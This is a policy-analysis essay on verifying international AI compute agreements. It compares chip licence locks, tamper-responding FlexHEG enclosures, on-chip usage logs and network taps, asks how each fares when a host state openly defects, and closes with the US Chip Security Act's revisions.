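Whoever controls the licence key can stop the chips, and a thief who copied it could keep them all running. If every copy were destroyed, no chip could ever renew its licence. Petrie recommends several encrypted backups kept far apart, secure hardware to store the keys, and separate keys for different batches of chips. More backups make accidental loss less likely but give a thief more places to steal the key from.

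*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* argues against giving the licence key to the chip maker, which might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. In the firmware version, though, the chip maker would still have final control. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip maker signs the firmware, so it could sign a version with a different key. A host with influence over the chip maker could use this to license itself. Petrie's embedded blocks avoid the problem by fixing the public key in the circuit, but then nobody can change it if a thief obtains the matching private key.

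Several governments could share the power to sign. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* gives the example of requiring two thirds of the approved regulators to sign. With nine regulators, a thief would need six keys, and one hostile government could not block a renewal, though any four together could.

This works less well for a treaty between two rivals. If either state's signature is enough, the host can license its own chips and the lock is useless. If every licence needs both, each state can stop the other's chips. Fear of retaliation might restrain them, but a serious quarrel could shut down both fleets. Adding a third signatory and requiring two of the three signatures would prevent that, since each state could license its own chips with only the third party's agreement. The third party would then decide every dispute, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues think it extremely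 difficult to find a body that all the major powers would trust with that authority.

Ansari found no prototype of shared control and lists basic questions that remain open, including what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. If silence counts as refusal, one government's computer failure could stop another's chips. If it counts as consent, a host could try to keep its chips running by cutting off contact with the signatories who would have refused.

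Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which a small, known group of the host's own chips would approve the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with them. The verifier would see any request to license a hidden data centre, but it could not coerce the host by withholding licences. The host would still need secure backups in case someone sabotaged the approving chips. But if the host expelled the monitors, it could keep approving licences indefinitely.

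## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: enclosures that react to tampering

A host with the chips in its own laboratory can try to open them to steal a key or remove a licence lock. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would seal each accelerator in an enclosure that detects tampering and reacts to it. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues turned it into a first full design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). The British research agency ARIA commissioned a longer study, which appeared in 2025.

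Dalrymple's version would have enforced agreed rules entirely inside the device, so that no authority needed to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues dropped that aim in 2025, at least for early versions, because it would require almost flawless protection against tampering. They thought nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it was widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. The proposal closest to working without the host's consent would therefore still need that consent at first.

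### A second processor on the data path

The enclosure contains the accelerator, its memory and a second, much simpler computer called the guarantee processor. In the most robust version, this processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. It can read the traffic, encrypt and sign whatever leaves, and block anything that breaks a rule. The verifier can then treat the accelerator as a black box and doesn't have to trust parts that only Nvidia understands.

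The arithmetic one accelerator does in a large training run looks much like any other arithmetic, so the guarantee processors have to combine their records. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how they could count the operations used to produce a model. Each enclosure attaches a log to the data it sends, listing every accelerator that contributed and how much work each has done. The receiving enclosure merges this log with its own, keeping the highest figure for each accelerator.

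Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add its own 2,000 to B's total of 3,000, which already includes them, and get 5,000. With separate entries for A and B, the log correctly totals 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

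The guarantee processors could report this count, or prevent a run from exceeding an agreed limit. They could also restrict how chips connect to one another. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could still run a model for users efficiently but could not contribute much to a large distributed training run.

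Once the host state stops cooperating, a rule of this kind has an advantage over an expiring licence because nobody has to renew it. The country's hospitals and banks could keep using their chips while large training runs stayed blocked. But any mistakes in the rule when cooperation ended would also remain, since the verifier would need the host's help to correct them.

If the parties had set up the guarantee processor only to report, the host could disconnect the sealed chip from the network and it would keep computing, because the enclosure only protects the rules already inside it.

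### Erasing the key or disabling the chip

In one design, a fine conducting mesh runs through the enclosure's walls, and a circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if the mesh is cut. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature. Several sensors can each trigger the response, so an attacker cannot succeed by disabling just one. A battery keeps the sensors working when the machine has no power, and in the 2024 design the loss of the battery also triggers the response.

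The milder response to tampering erases the chip's secrets, so the chip can no longer sign reports, though it may still compute. This is a serious loss for a host that is cheating covertly, because it needs the signing key to forge reports or to let a stand-in answer location checks. A host that has openly stopped cooperating loses very little, because it no longer needs to forge reports.

Erasing a secret could also stop the chip if the chip needed that secret to run. A physically unclonable function could provide such a secret by deriving a key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure wall. Damaging the wall would destroy the key, even without a battery. If the chip's firmware were encrypted with the key, the chip could not start once the key was destroyed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* doubts that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who could use one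 readable copy of the firmware to unlock every device. A single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. Deriving the key might also take seconds, which would be too slow to stop some attacks without other sensors.

The stronger response disables the chip permanently. Designers could spread thousands or millions of antifuses through it. An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently under a high voltage. Closing the antifuses would stop the chip's arithmetic circuits from working. Nearby capacitors would hold enough energy to do this even if the attacker had cut the power. The chip maker would have to include antifuses in the original design. For existing chips, larger capacitors could instead send a damaging surge through critical components.

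The table shows what each kind of enclosure achieves if it works as intended.

| Enclosure | What the host has after opening it | How the verifier can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | A working chip, perhaps with its keys | An inspector examines the enclosure |
| Erases secrets | A chip that may compute but cannot sign | The chip fails its next check-in |
| Disables the chip | A dead chip | The chip fails its next check-in |

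### Noticing from a distance

Inspectors have to find the traces of tampering on a tamper-evident enclosure, so the 2024 design recommends these enclosures only where inspectors have access and the verifier doesn't need to prevent misuse immediately. With a tamper-responding enclosure, the verifier can notice a problem from abroad. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that the verifier investigate any accelerator that misses one.

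Reporting tampering to a remote verifier works only while the host lets the signals through. If the host blocks every check-in, the verifier cannot tell an opened chip from a disconnected one. The mechanism that disables the chip after tampering would still work, because it needs no connection and no decision by anyone abroad.

If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 chips, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each. Owners might accept that cost, but a host that was still cooperating could hide a few dozen practice attempts at tampering among the false alarms. The verifier could make this harder by requiring owners to hand over every dead chip, still in its enclosure, for a laboratory to examine.

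The host has its own reason to worry about an enclosure that can destroy the chip inside it, because a foreign power able to trigger the response remotely could quickly disable the country's chips. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors and the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor so that no message could trigger the response. The host would still need to confirm that the manufacturer had built them that way.

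### Certified modules and much hotter chips

Engineers have protected small cryptographic processors with sealed enclosures for decades. The US standard FIPS 140 grades their physical defences up to level 4. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that, as of April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the level 4 rating. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model.

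A level 4 certificate is good evidence that an enclosure resists skilled attackers. It is much weaker evidence that the enclosure would resist a state, because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, the current version of the standard was not written explicitly with nation-states in mind. Manufacturers also publish little about how their enclosures work, partly to make attacks harder. A treaty between rivals would need an open design that both sides could examine, so the enclosure would lose whatever protection secrecy provides.

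Accelerators are also much harder to enclose than cryptographic modules. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the heat has to get out without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools. In the 2024 design's calculation, a 700-watt chip behind two centimetres of solid copper would be about 42°C hotter than the copper's outer surface, or 62°C if that surface were at 20°C. That is manageable, but newer chips give off more heat. Another option is to circulate liquid inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall. Large temperature swings might also disturb the sensors and cause false alarms.

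Repairs are just as awkward, because nobody should be able to open a sealed enclosure. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. With one chip per enclosure, technicians can replace the whole unit.

Larger enclosures would be quicker to design, but they would need spare chips. If 0.45 percent of chips failed each year, the rate at the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, more than a quarter of sealed 72-chip racks would lose at least one chip annually. An attacker who defeated one rack would also get 72 chips. One chip per enclosure is therefore the safer choice, if manufacturers can solve the cooling problem at that size.

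### How close the enclosures are to use

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposed a programme costing $10 million to $100 million and aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. It put tamper-evident enclosures first because existing seals and cameras might make them available within one to three years. A system that also monitored the chip's work might be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to add to existing machines. Scher and Thiergart were somewhat more optimistic in 2024, writing that one version could likely be designed and tested in less than two years, before retrofitting began.

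Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would be more secure but would take longer to deploy. Once a manufacturer begins active work, it might need one to four years to change its designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in leading AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

These schedules describe when some version could exist, which may be well before any version could resist a state. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates from leading firms that such resistance would take 18 months to four years to develop. Petrie and colleagues warned in 2025 that early versions might have to compromise on security. In their 2024 design, they were unsure whether states could defeat the best enclosures, but by April 2025 their *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concluded that states probably could, at an unknown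 cost per device.

Early hardware has tested parts of the idea. The 2024 project included a demonstration unit that cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor, and was not designed to meet all the security requirements. In August 2025, Mehmet Sencan reported in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* on using small explosive charges on the Nvidia P100, an older accelerator. Of eight tests, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had little clear effect.

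Those tests showed that destruction is possible but depends heavily on the arrangement. They did not include a tamper sensor, so they did not establish whether a complete system would react in time. Explosives would also need permits and special handling, so they are an unlikely choice for a data centre with 100,000 chips.

AI companies may pay for some of the remaining work, since they want to stop thieves from copying their models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for protecting AI systems against states, tells buyers to specify tamper protection before the chip's design goes to the factory. However, a company protecting its own model wants the enclosure to work and can guard the building around it, while a host planning to break an agreement wants the enclosure to fail.

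### Whether two rivals can trust the same chip

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks researchers should give much less priority to building processors that rival states can both trust. Cankaya argues in the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nobody can prove a chip free of hidden flaws. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could plant a flaw by slightly changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. The change adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

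This is a serious problem for FlexHEG, which relies partly on publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. A better defence in the FlexHEG proposals is to put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and accept a result only if two agree. An attacker would then have to corrupt two supply chains to pass a false result. But the three processors would share one enclosure, and a state that helped design the enclosure could leave a weakness in it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out.

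Nuclear arms controllers have faced the same difficulty. They wanted instruments that could confirm an object was a warhead without revealing how it was built. The host had to trust the instrument to keep its secrets, and the inspector had to trust the result. Cankaya writes that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

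A guarantee processor would be far simpler than an accelerator, but still complex by the standards of nuclear verification. Ideally, it would be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell accelerator, while also handling encryption and updates. The sealed seismic stations had an easier task, because they only had to sign readings that the host was free to see. The nuclear record therefore gives good reason to doubt that two rivals will soon agree on a trustworthy guarantee processor.

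Cankaya concludes that physical guarding with cameras, sensors and perhaps guards of diverse backgrounds will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Seals and tamper-reacting hardware would be extra layers. In his design, each side relies on computers it built itself, and the two sides compare results. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple optical ones that they could inspect.

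That arrangement is more convincing than FlexHEG for catching a covert cheat, since neither side has to trust the other's silicon. But Cankaya assumes the host wants to stay covert. A host that has stopped pretending can expel the guards, disconnect the equipment and run anything on the chips. A sealed enclosure that keeps enforcing a rule could still restrain such a host, if it had no flaw the host could exploit.

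The likelihood of such a flaw depends on who made the hardware. A Gulf state that imports American accelerators has had little chance to plant a backdoor in them, so it would have to find a mistake. The United States would be in a much stronger position as a host, as it is with firmware updates, so China would have good reason to doubt enclosures in the United States even if an independent laboratory had tested a sample and found nothing wrong.

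### A state with years and spare chips

Defenders of hardware security can reply that a host would have to defeat thousands of enclosures one at a time. Ansari notes that an enclosure lets designers focus their defences on a single hardened perimeter. Anyone who got through it would still have to tamper with the chip itself, and Petrie says that most common tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the tiny features of advanced accelerators.

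These obstacles are hardest to overcome for a host that must work in secret. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that after an open break, a state might assign thousands of experts to look for weaknesses and then make a successful attack routine. Its progress would depend on the equipment available, the time each enclosure took and the share of attempts that succeeded.

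Those figures are unknown, but an invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose a host has 20,000 H100s, each in an enclosure that blocks large training runs and disables the chip if it detects an intrusion. The host already has a method of getting past the enclosure that works half the time, and 200 teams each open one enclosure per working day. After 100 working days, or 20 weeks, the host has 10,000 usable chips and has destroyed the other 10,000, worth about $300 million.

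If the host puts each chip to work as soon as it is freed, at the training speed assumed earlier, it reaches 10²⁶ operations about a year after the teams start. Without the enclosures, all 20,000 chips would have reached that total in about five months. The enclosures therefore delay the host by about seven months, plus the time it needed to develop the method.

If nine attempts in ten succeeded, the host would need less than eight months. If half succeeded but a team needed a week for each enclosure, the host would need about 21 months. The time per enclosure therefore matters at least as much as the number of chips the host loses. Hiring more teams would shorten the delay, although trained staff and specialised equipment might be hard to find.

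Practice would be cheap by comparison, since ruining 500 chips would cost $15 million, or 2.5 percent of the fleet. Practising before the host stops cooperating would be harder, because it would have to explain every chip it ruined. If the verifier insisted on collecting dead chips, the host might have to do most of its learning afterwards, which would lengthen the delay. This wouldn't work if the host could buy identical enclosures elsewhere or had helped to manufacture them.

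Delaying a host by a year is useful when computing power grows quickly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites an estimate that the world's installed Nvidia computing power was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if a host took a year after the break to free its chips, their share of the total would have fallen by more than half.

As with licence locks, the calculation no longer holds if the host finds a shared flaw, here one in the guarantee processor's firmware that it can exploit without touching the mesh or setting off a sensor. The host might need to open only a few enclosures to find one, and a state with several years and no need for secrecy would have a good chance of succeeding.

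## Usage logs: sampled chips and network taps

A usage log records what chips have computed, so that a verifier can find a forbidden training run among thousands of permitted jobs. It does not limit what a host can do with its chips, as expiring licences and sealed enclosures are meant to. The record can be kept inside the chip or collected from the cables outside.

### Fingerprints of a model in training

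*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an on-chip log based on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts at every step. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of the weights. At random moments the firmware pauses the chip, copies its share to the host's own storage and computes a hash of it, which serves as a fingerprint. The moments have to be random because a host that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

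The firmware either keeps the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip cannot resume work until the server acknowledges the hash.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that a host with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and firmware checks, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would find.

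A hash alone doesn't show what the chip was training, so the host has to produce a training transcript for each one. The transcript contains the settings, the data in order and copies of the whole model saved during training. The host and the verifier check it on a small group of computers that both trust and that have no outside connection. They choose short segments of the training, re-run each from one saved copy and check whether the result is close to the next copy. If the transcript passes, the verifier can work out how much computation the run used and whether its data broke any rule, without taking the data away.

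The transcript check is the least finished part of the design. Researchers have already fooled early versions of it, and a state might spend more on a false transcript than on the training it wants to hide. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem. As a partial defence, the chips could log a hash of the settings and training data before the run begins, when the fingerprints that a false account would have to match don't yet exist. It is unclear how to do this for online reinforcement learning, where the training data are generated during the run.

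The log also covers only chips that run the logging firmware. Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt for now.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction *f* of the host's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors pick *n* chips at random. Each pick misses the run with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one of the guilty chips is

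1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the chips took part, 100 inspections have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and 300 have a 95 percent chance. The size of the fleet doesn't matter, so 300 inspections work as well for three million chips as for thirty thousand. With no inspections, the chance of finding anything is zero, however good the logs are.

A chip used in the run provides evidence of it only if the chip saved a fingerprint. Shavit assumes that chips save one every ten days on average, so about 5 percent of chips save none in a given month. That lowers the chance of detection from 95 percent to about 94 percent.

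Fleet size does matter when the verifier is looking for a run of a certain size, because the same run occupies a smaller share of a larger fleet. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. A fleet of 100,000 H100s would need about 60, and a fleet of ten million about 6,000. For a run one fiftieth of that size, the figures rise to about 3,000 and 300,000. (Strictly, the run has to reach twice the stated size, because fingerprints from before it crossed the limit prove nothing.)

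Detecting very large runs would take a manageable number of inspectors. Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of 10²⁵ operations would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires, so a verifier worried about that capability would have to look for smaller and smaller runs and pay for more inspections.

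### Taps on the cables

Cankaya prefers verification that doesn't rely on the chip. He doubts that two rivals can trust the same chips, and he wants a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, whereas new chips take years. He thinks the system should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

His design records network traffic instead. It divides the servers into groups, perhaps of a few hundred accelerators each. Each group can reach the outside world only through a network tap, a device that copies the data passing along a cable. The tap hashes the traffic with a fixed circuit and no software, which leaves an attacker very little to exploit. It cannot distinguish a customer's question from a file transfer.

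Only these hashes leave the country, as cryptographic commitments to the traffic. An optical splitter gives the host and the verifier the same stream, and the host recomputes the hashes from its own copy to check that the tap is sending nothing else. The host keeps the plain data and can add a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random for checking, and the host takes the matching data into a sealed auditing room on its own site. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and repeats the declared computation. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and if nothing is wrong, it need only list the hashes they checked.

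The sampling formula applies here too, but each sample can be a single piece of work instead of a whole chip, so a verifier can check many more samples. If it checks 3,000 at random and finds no violations, it can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of the work broke the rules.

Training is harder to tap than the use of a finished model because it involves far heavier traffic among many more chips. The guarded perimeter would have to surround the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to read the fast links inside it. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping every link between chips would require changes to proprietary networking hardware, and that taps farther away miss much of the traffic. Encrypted traffic is useless as evidence unless the host shares the key. The taps are therefore probably better for checking how a state uses its models than for finding the large training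 runs that Shavit had in mind.

A tap records only what passes through it, so the host must have no other way to move data in or out. Cankaya would have the verifier continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Sensors would check for radio and sound signals, and inspectors would remove randomly chosen optical parts for examination. He doesn't expect to stop every leak, but aims to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a host would need about 25 years to smuggle out a 100-gigabyte model, but could send a page of text in less than 30 seconds.

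Cankaya's approach therefore relies on controlling the building instead of trusting the chip. This is sensible while the host is trying to look honest, but an openly defiant host can retake the building within hours.

### The first days of a break

Suppose a host state with 20,000 H100s openly stops cooperating. It sends the guards and inspectors home and cuts every link to the verifier.

If the site has taps, new commitments stop arriving when the host stops cooperating, and the verifier notices within minutes. The chips keep working, because a tap can't slow them down. If the verifier then asks the host to reveal the data behind some of the previous week's hashes, and the agreement allows 48 hours, the host fails the challenge if it doesn't bring the data to the auditing room in that time. Cankaya treats missing data as an outright failure.

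The verifier now has a dated list of hashes but cannot recover the data from them, and the host may soon delete that data. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host might store such records for only a short time, perhaps days, to protect users' privacy. With a seven-day limit, the host could delete everything from before the break within a week without violating the storage rule. An agreement could forbid deletion once the commitments stop, but this host has already stopped following the agreement and might ignore that rule too.

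If Shavit's chips keep their hashes on board and the host stops cooperating without announcing it, inspectors may not find out until the next inspection, possibly a month away. But the chips keep recording, so if the host readmits inspectors after three months, each chip that has been running will hold about nine hashes from that period, and the host will have to explain them. Location checks leave no such record. To hide a forbidden run, the host would have to alter the logs without leaving traces, withhold the chips or never let the inspectors back in.

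In the version that reports to a server, each chip freezes at its next fingerprint because no acknowledgement arrives. With 20,000 chips, one freezes about every 43 seconds at first, so a training run that needs all its chips in step keeps stalling. If the host moved the work to the chips still running, the fleet could do about 7 × 10²⁴ operations before every chip froze, as much as with a ten-day licence.

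Shavit calls the framework "fundamentally non-coercive" because it needs the host's continuing consent. That description fits logs stored on the chip, but not a chip that stops unless a foreign server replies, which would be an off-switch. A long network failure would stop an honest host's chips too. A host that could load its own firmware could disable the off-switch on all its chips.

### What the old evidence is still worth

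The results of completed checks remain valid. If 3,000 random checks in June found nothing wrong, the 95 percent confidence about June's work is just as justified in December, though it doesn't extend to July's work. The verifier does lose the chance to recheck old records. Cankaya wanted newer software to be able to examine them, so that a cheat would have to fool tests nobody had written yet, but those tests need the plain data.

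The unopened hashes still commit the host to one version of its past data. If the host returns to the agreement after a change of government, the verifier can challenge hashes from before the break. The host cannot substitute less incriminating data, so it can only produce the original data or admit that it is gone.

The list of declared chips stays useful for longer, but in a different way. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre registers what its chips have done and shows that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation. In a 30-day month, 20,000 chips provide 600,000 chip-days. If verified work explains 590,000 of them, the other 10,000 could hide at most about 3.5 × 10²³ operations at the training speed assumed earlier, which is about a third of 1 percent of 10²⁶.

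After the break, every chip-day is unexplained, and the host can exceed that month's margin by Monday evening. The verifier can still use the inventory to set an upper limit on how much training the host could have done, but that limit rises by about 7 × 10²³ operations a day.

Even this limit holds only if the host gets no new chips. If the host's computing power grew as fast as the world's installed Nvidia capacity, which grows 2.3-fold a year, the chips on the old list would make up less than half of its total after a year. If exporters cut off its supply and it had no chip factories of its own, the number of chips on the list would remain a good upper limit for several years, even after the verifier had lost track of where they were.

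### Telling a fault from a breach

Most trouble with logs would come from a host that was still cooperating, or appeared to be. A hash mismatch could result from cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a mistake in the auditing software, and the verifier can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Cankaya warns that the system deters nobody if the host can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a reason not to escalate on ambiguous technical evidence.

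Random hardware errors are too rare to explain repeated mismatches in re-run work. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. Counting each accelerator as one device, 20,000 of them would have an error about once every ten weeks. A verifier that re-ran one thousandth of the work would encounter one about every 190 years. Even if the error rate were ten times higher, a host that blamed such errors for two mismatches in a year would not be believable.

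Bad record-keeping is a much more likely innocent cause. To repeat a computation exactly, the auditing clusters need records of the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how the host divided the work among its chips and how many requests it processed together. That last number changes constantly, and one wrong entry can produce a mismatch. But the host can correct an honest mistake, and the repeated computation should then match. It would be much harder to find innocent settings that reproduced the output of a hidden job. If the three clusters disagree, the fault may well be in the auditing room.

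Lost data should also be rare. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records of a model's use costs about 0.01 percent as much as processing them, so an honest host can afford a second copy.

In a typical month, about 1,000 of the 20,000 chips would have no fingerprint by chance, so a verifier using Shavit's logs has to look at the pattern across chips rather than at a single empty log. Among 300 inspected chips, about 15 should have empty logs. If 50 do, someone has probably interfered with the logging or left many chips switched off, and electricity records could help show which.

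Statistics can justify an investigation, but someone still has to carry it out. Baker and colleagues list responses available to the verifier, in order of increasing severity: ask for clarification, investigate one site more closely, demand more revealing tests, ask the host to switch off the suspect machines, or impose a partial penalty. They recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to settle ambiguities early, like those under arms-control treaties.

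All but the last of these responses need the host to cooperate by answering the questions, admitting the extra inspectors, releasing more information and turning off the machines. A guilty host can therefore cooperate up to the step that would expose it and then find a reason to stop. Cankaya wants a procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves its details open. The simplest addition would be a deadline for each step, with an unfinished step counting as a breach. That would establish that the host had refused to be investigated, but not what it had done.

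The host also needs protection from false alarms. A verifier could make its device report a false fault to leak a little information or to create a pretext for a more intrusive search. Cankaya suggests agreeing on a maximum number of faults, beyond which the device itself comes under suspicion.

Even a proven violation may not show whether a cloud company cheated on its government's orders or without its knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and governments to report any violations they discover. A government that reports one of its own companies is probably not involved, while one that stays silent about a large run on its territory probably is. This inference is reasonable for a run on thousands of chips, but a government could report a company it had ordered to cheat once it expected the verifier to find out anyway.

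### Evidence from outside the site

Baker and colleagues group ways of verifying AI agreements into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if the others failed. The table shows how an open break by the host state would affect each layer.

| Layer | What it needs from the host | After the host expels the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A connection or inspections | No new reports that the host doesn't allow |
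| Network taps | A guarded site and the plain data | Old commitments |
| Power meters and other sensors | A guarded site and records of the work | Old readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Regular private contact with staff | Reports from staff who take the risk |
| Interviews | Access to staff | Only people who have left the country |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Continues, with uncertain results |

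The layers are largely independent when the host cheats in secret, because a flaw in a chip doesn't help it fool a power meter or silence an engineer. They are much less independent when the host openly stops cooperating, because five of the six rely on access that it can withdraw on the same day. Adding a second or third technical layer would make secret cheating riskier but would do little for a verifier who had lost access to all of them.

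People are harder to shut out than devices. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and a forbidden project of that size would involve many people who could reveal it. But Baker and colleagues note that a state could restrict the project to a small, closely watched group, and that AI may reduce the number of engineers it needs. A whistleblower programme is also much less useful without regular meetings, because staff must then find a safe way to make contact themselves.

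Satellite images and suppliers' records can provide some further evidence. A site with 20,000 H100s is large enough for a satellite to detect, so a verifier could probably tell whether the data centre was still running. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that methods that need no cooperation can show a state's broad activities, such as its investment in chips and power. They consider these methods "of limited use" for checking rules about computation, because other states cannot reliably learn in detail what a state is computing.

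An insider could provide that detail, and the archived hashes might then become useful again. If an engineer left the country with traffic data from before the break, the verifier could hash the data and look for matches in its archive. A match would show that the data were genuine and roughly when they had passed through the tap. But the engineer would need exact copies, and the archive would have no hashes for data from after the break.

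## The Chip Security Act, China's objections and the question of remote monitoring

Of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe, only national intelligence gathers evidence without the host's help. Yet governments have begun to argue about on-chip features as if these could too. The US Congress is close to requiring location checks or inventories for exported AI chips, and China's government has demanded that Nvidia explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to track or control a chip) in a chip made for the Chinese market. The American bill and China's reaction show what a verifier wants from these features and what a host fears, which makes the dispute a useful test of whether they amount to remote monitoring.

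### How the bill changed

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In June the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares the original bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) with the June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

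| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | A mechanism that verifies its location | Audits, company attestations, pings or another approved method |
| What companies must report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Possibly, any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
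| Stronger features, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling chips | Commerce studies ways to modify smuggled chips | Commerce has no duty to require a kill switch |

Both versions allow software, firmware, hardware or physical security. But under the June text, the Department of Commerce could carry out the Act without using any on-chip feature. Audits require the owner's cooperation and visas from the host state. The "attestations" are statements by a company, usually an American one, that it still controls and can account for all its chips, rather than signed reports produced by the chips. Only the pings use a chip's own key. The text does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so pings would probably rely on whatever protection existing designs give their keys. Chips already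 abroad would need no mechanism unless someone re-exported them or transferred them to another user.

The committee's version made the reporting duty stricter but slower. Under the 2025 text, a licence holder had to report only credible information that a chip had gone astray, and a missed check-in might not have qualified. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. If a host state blocked every ping, companies would have to report every chip that failed to respond, even without proof of wrongdoing. But the rule allows a reasonable time for repairs. If Commerce set that time at 30 days, a reseller would have a month to ship chips elsewhere before anyone had to report them missing. The June amendment weakens the duty further, because Commerce's final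 rule "may include" it, whereas the committee's version made it compulsory.

Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an owner can prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports her first point, since the dummy servers allegedly passed both an inspection and a later audit. She also objects to the delays, as Commerce has two years to assess stronger features and up to two more to require them.

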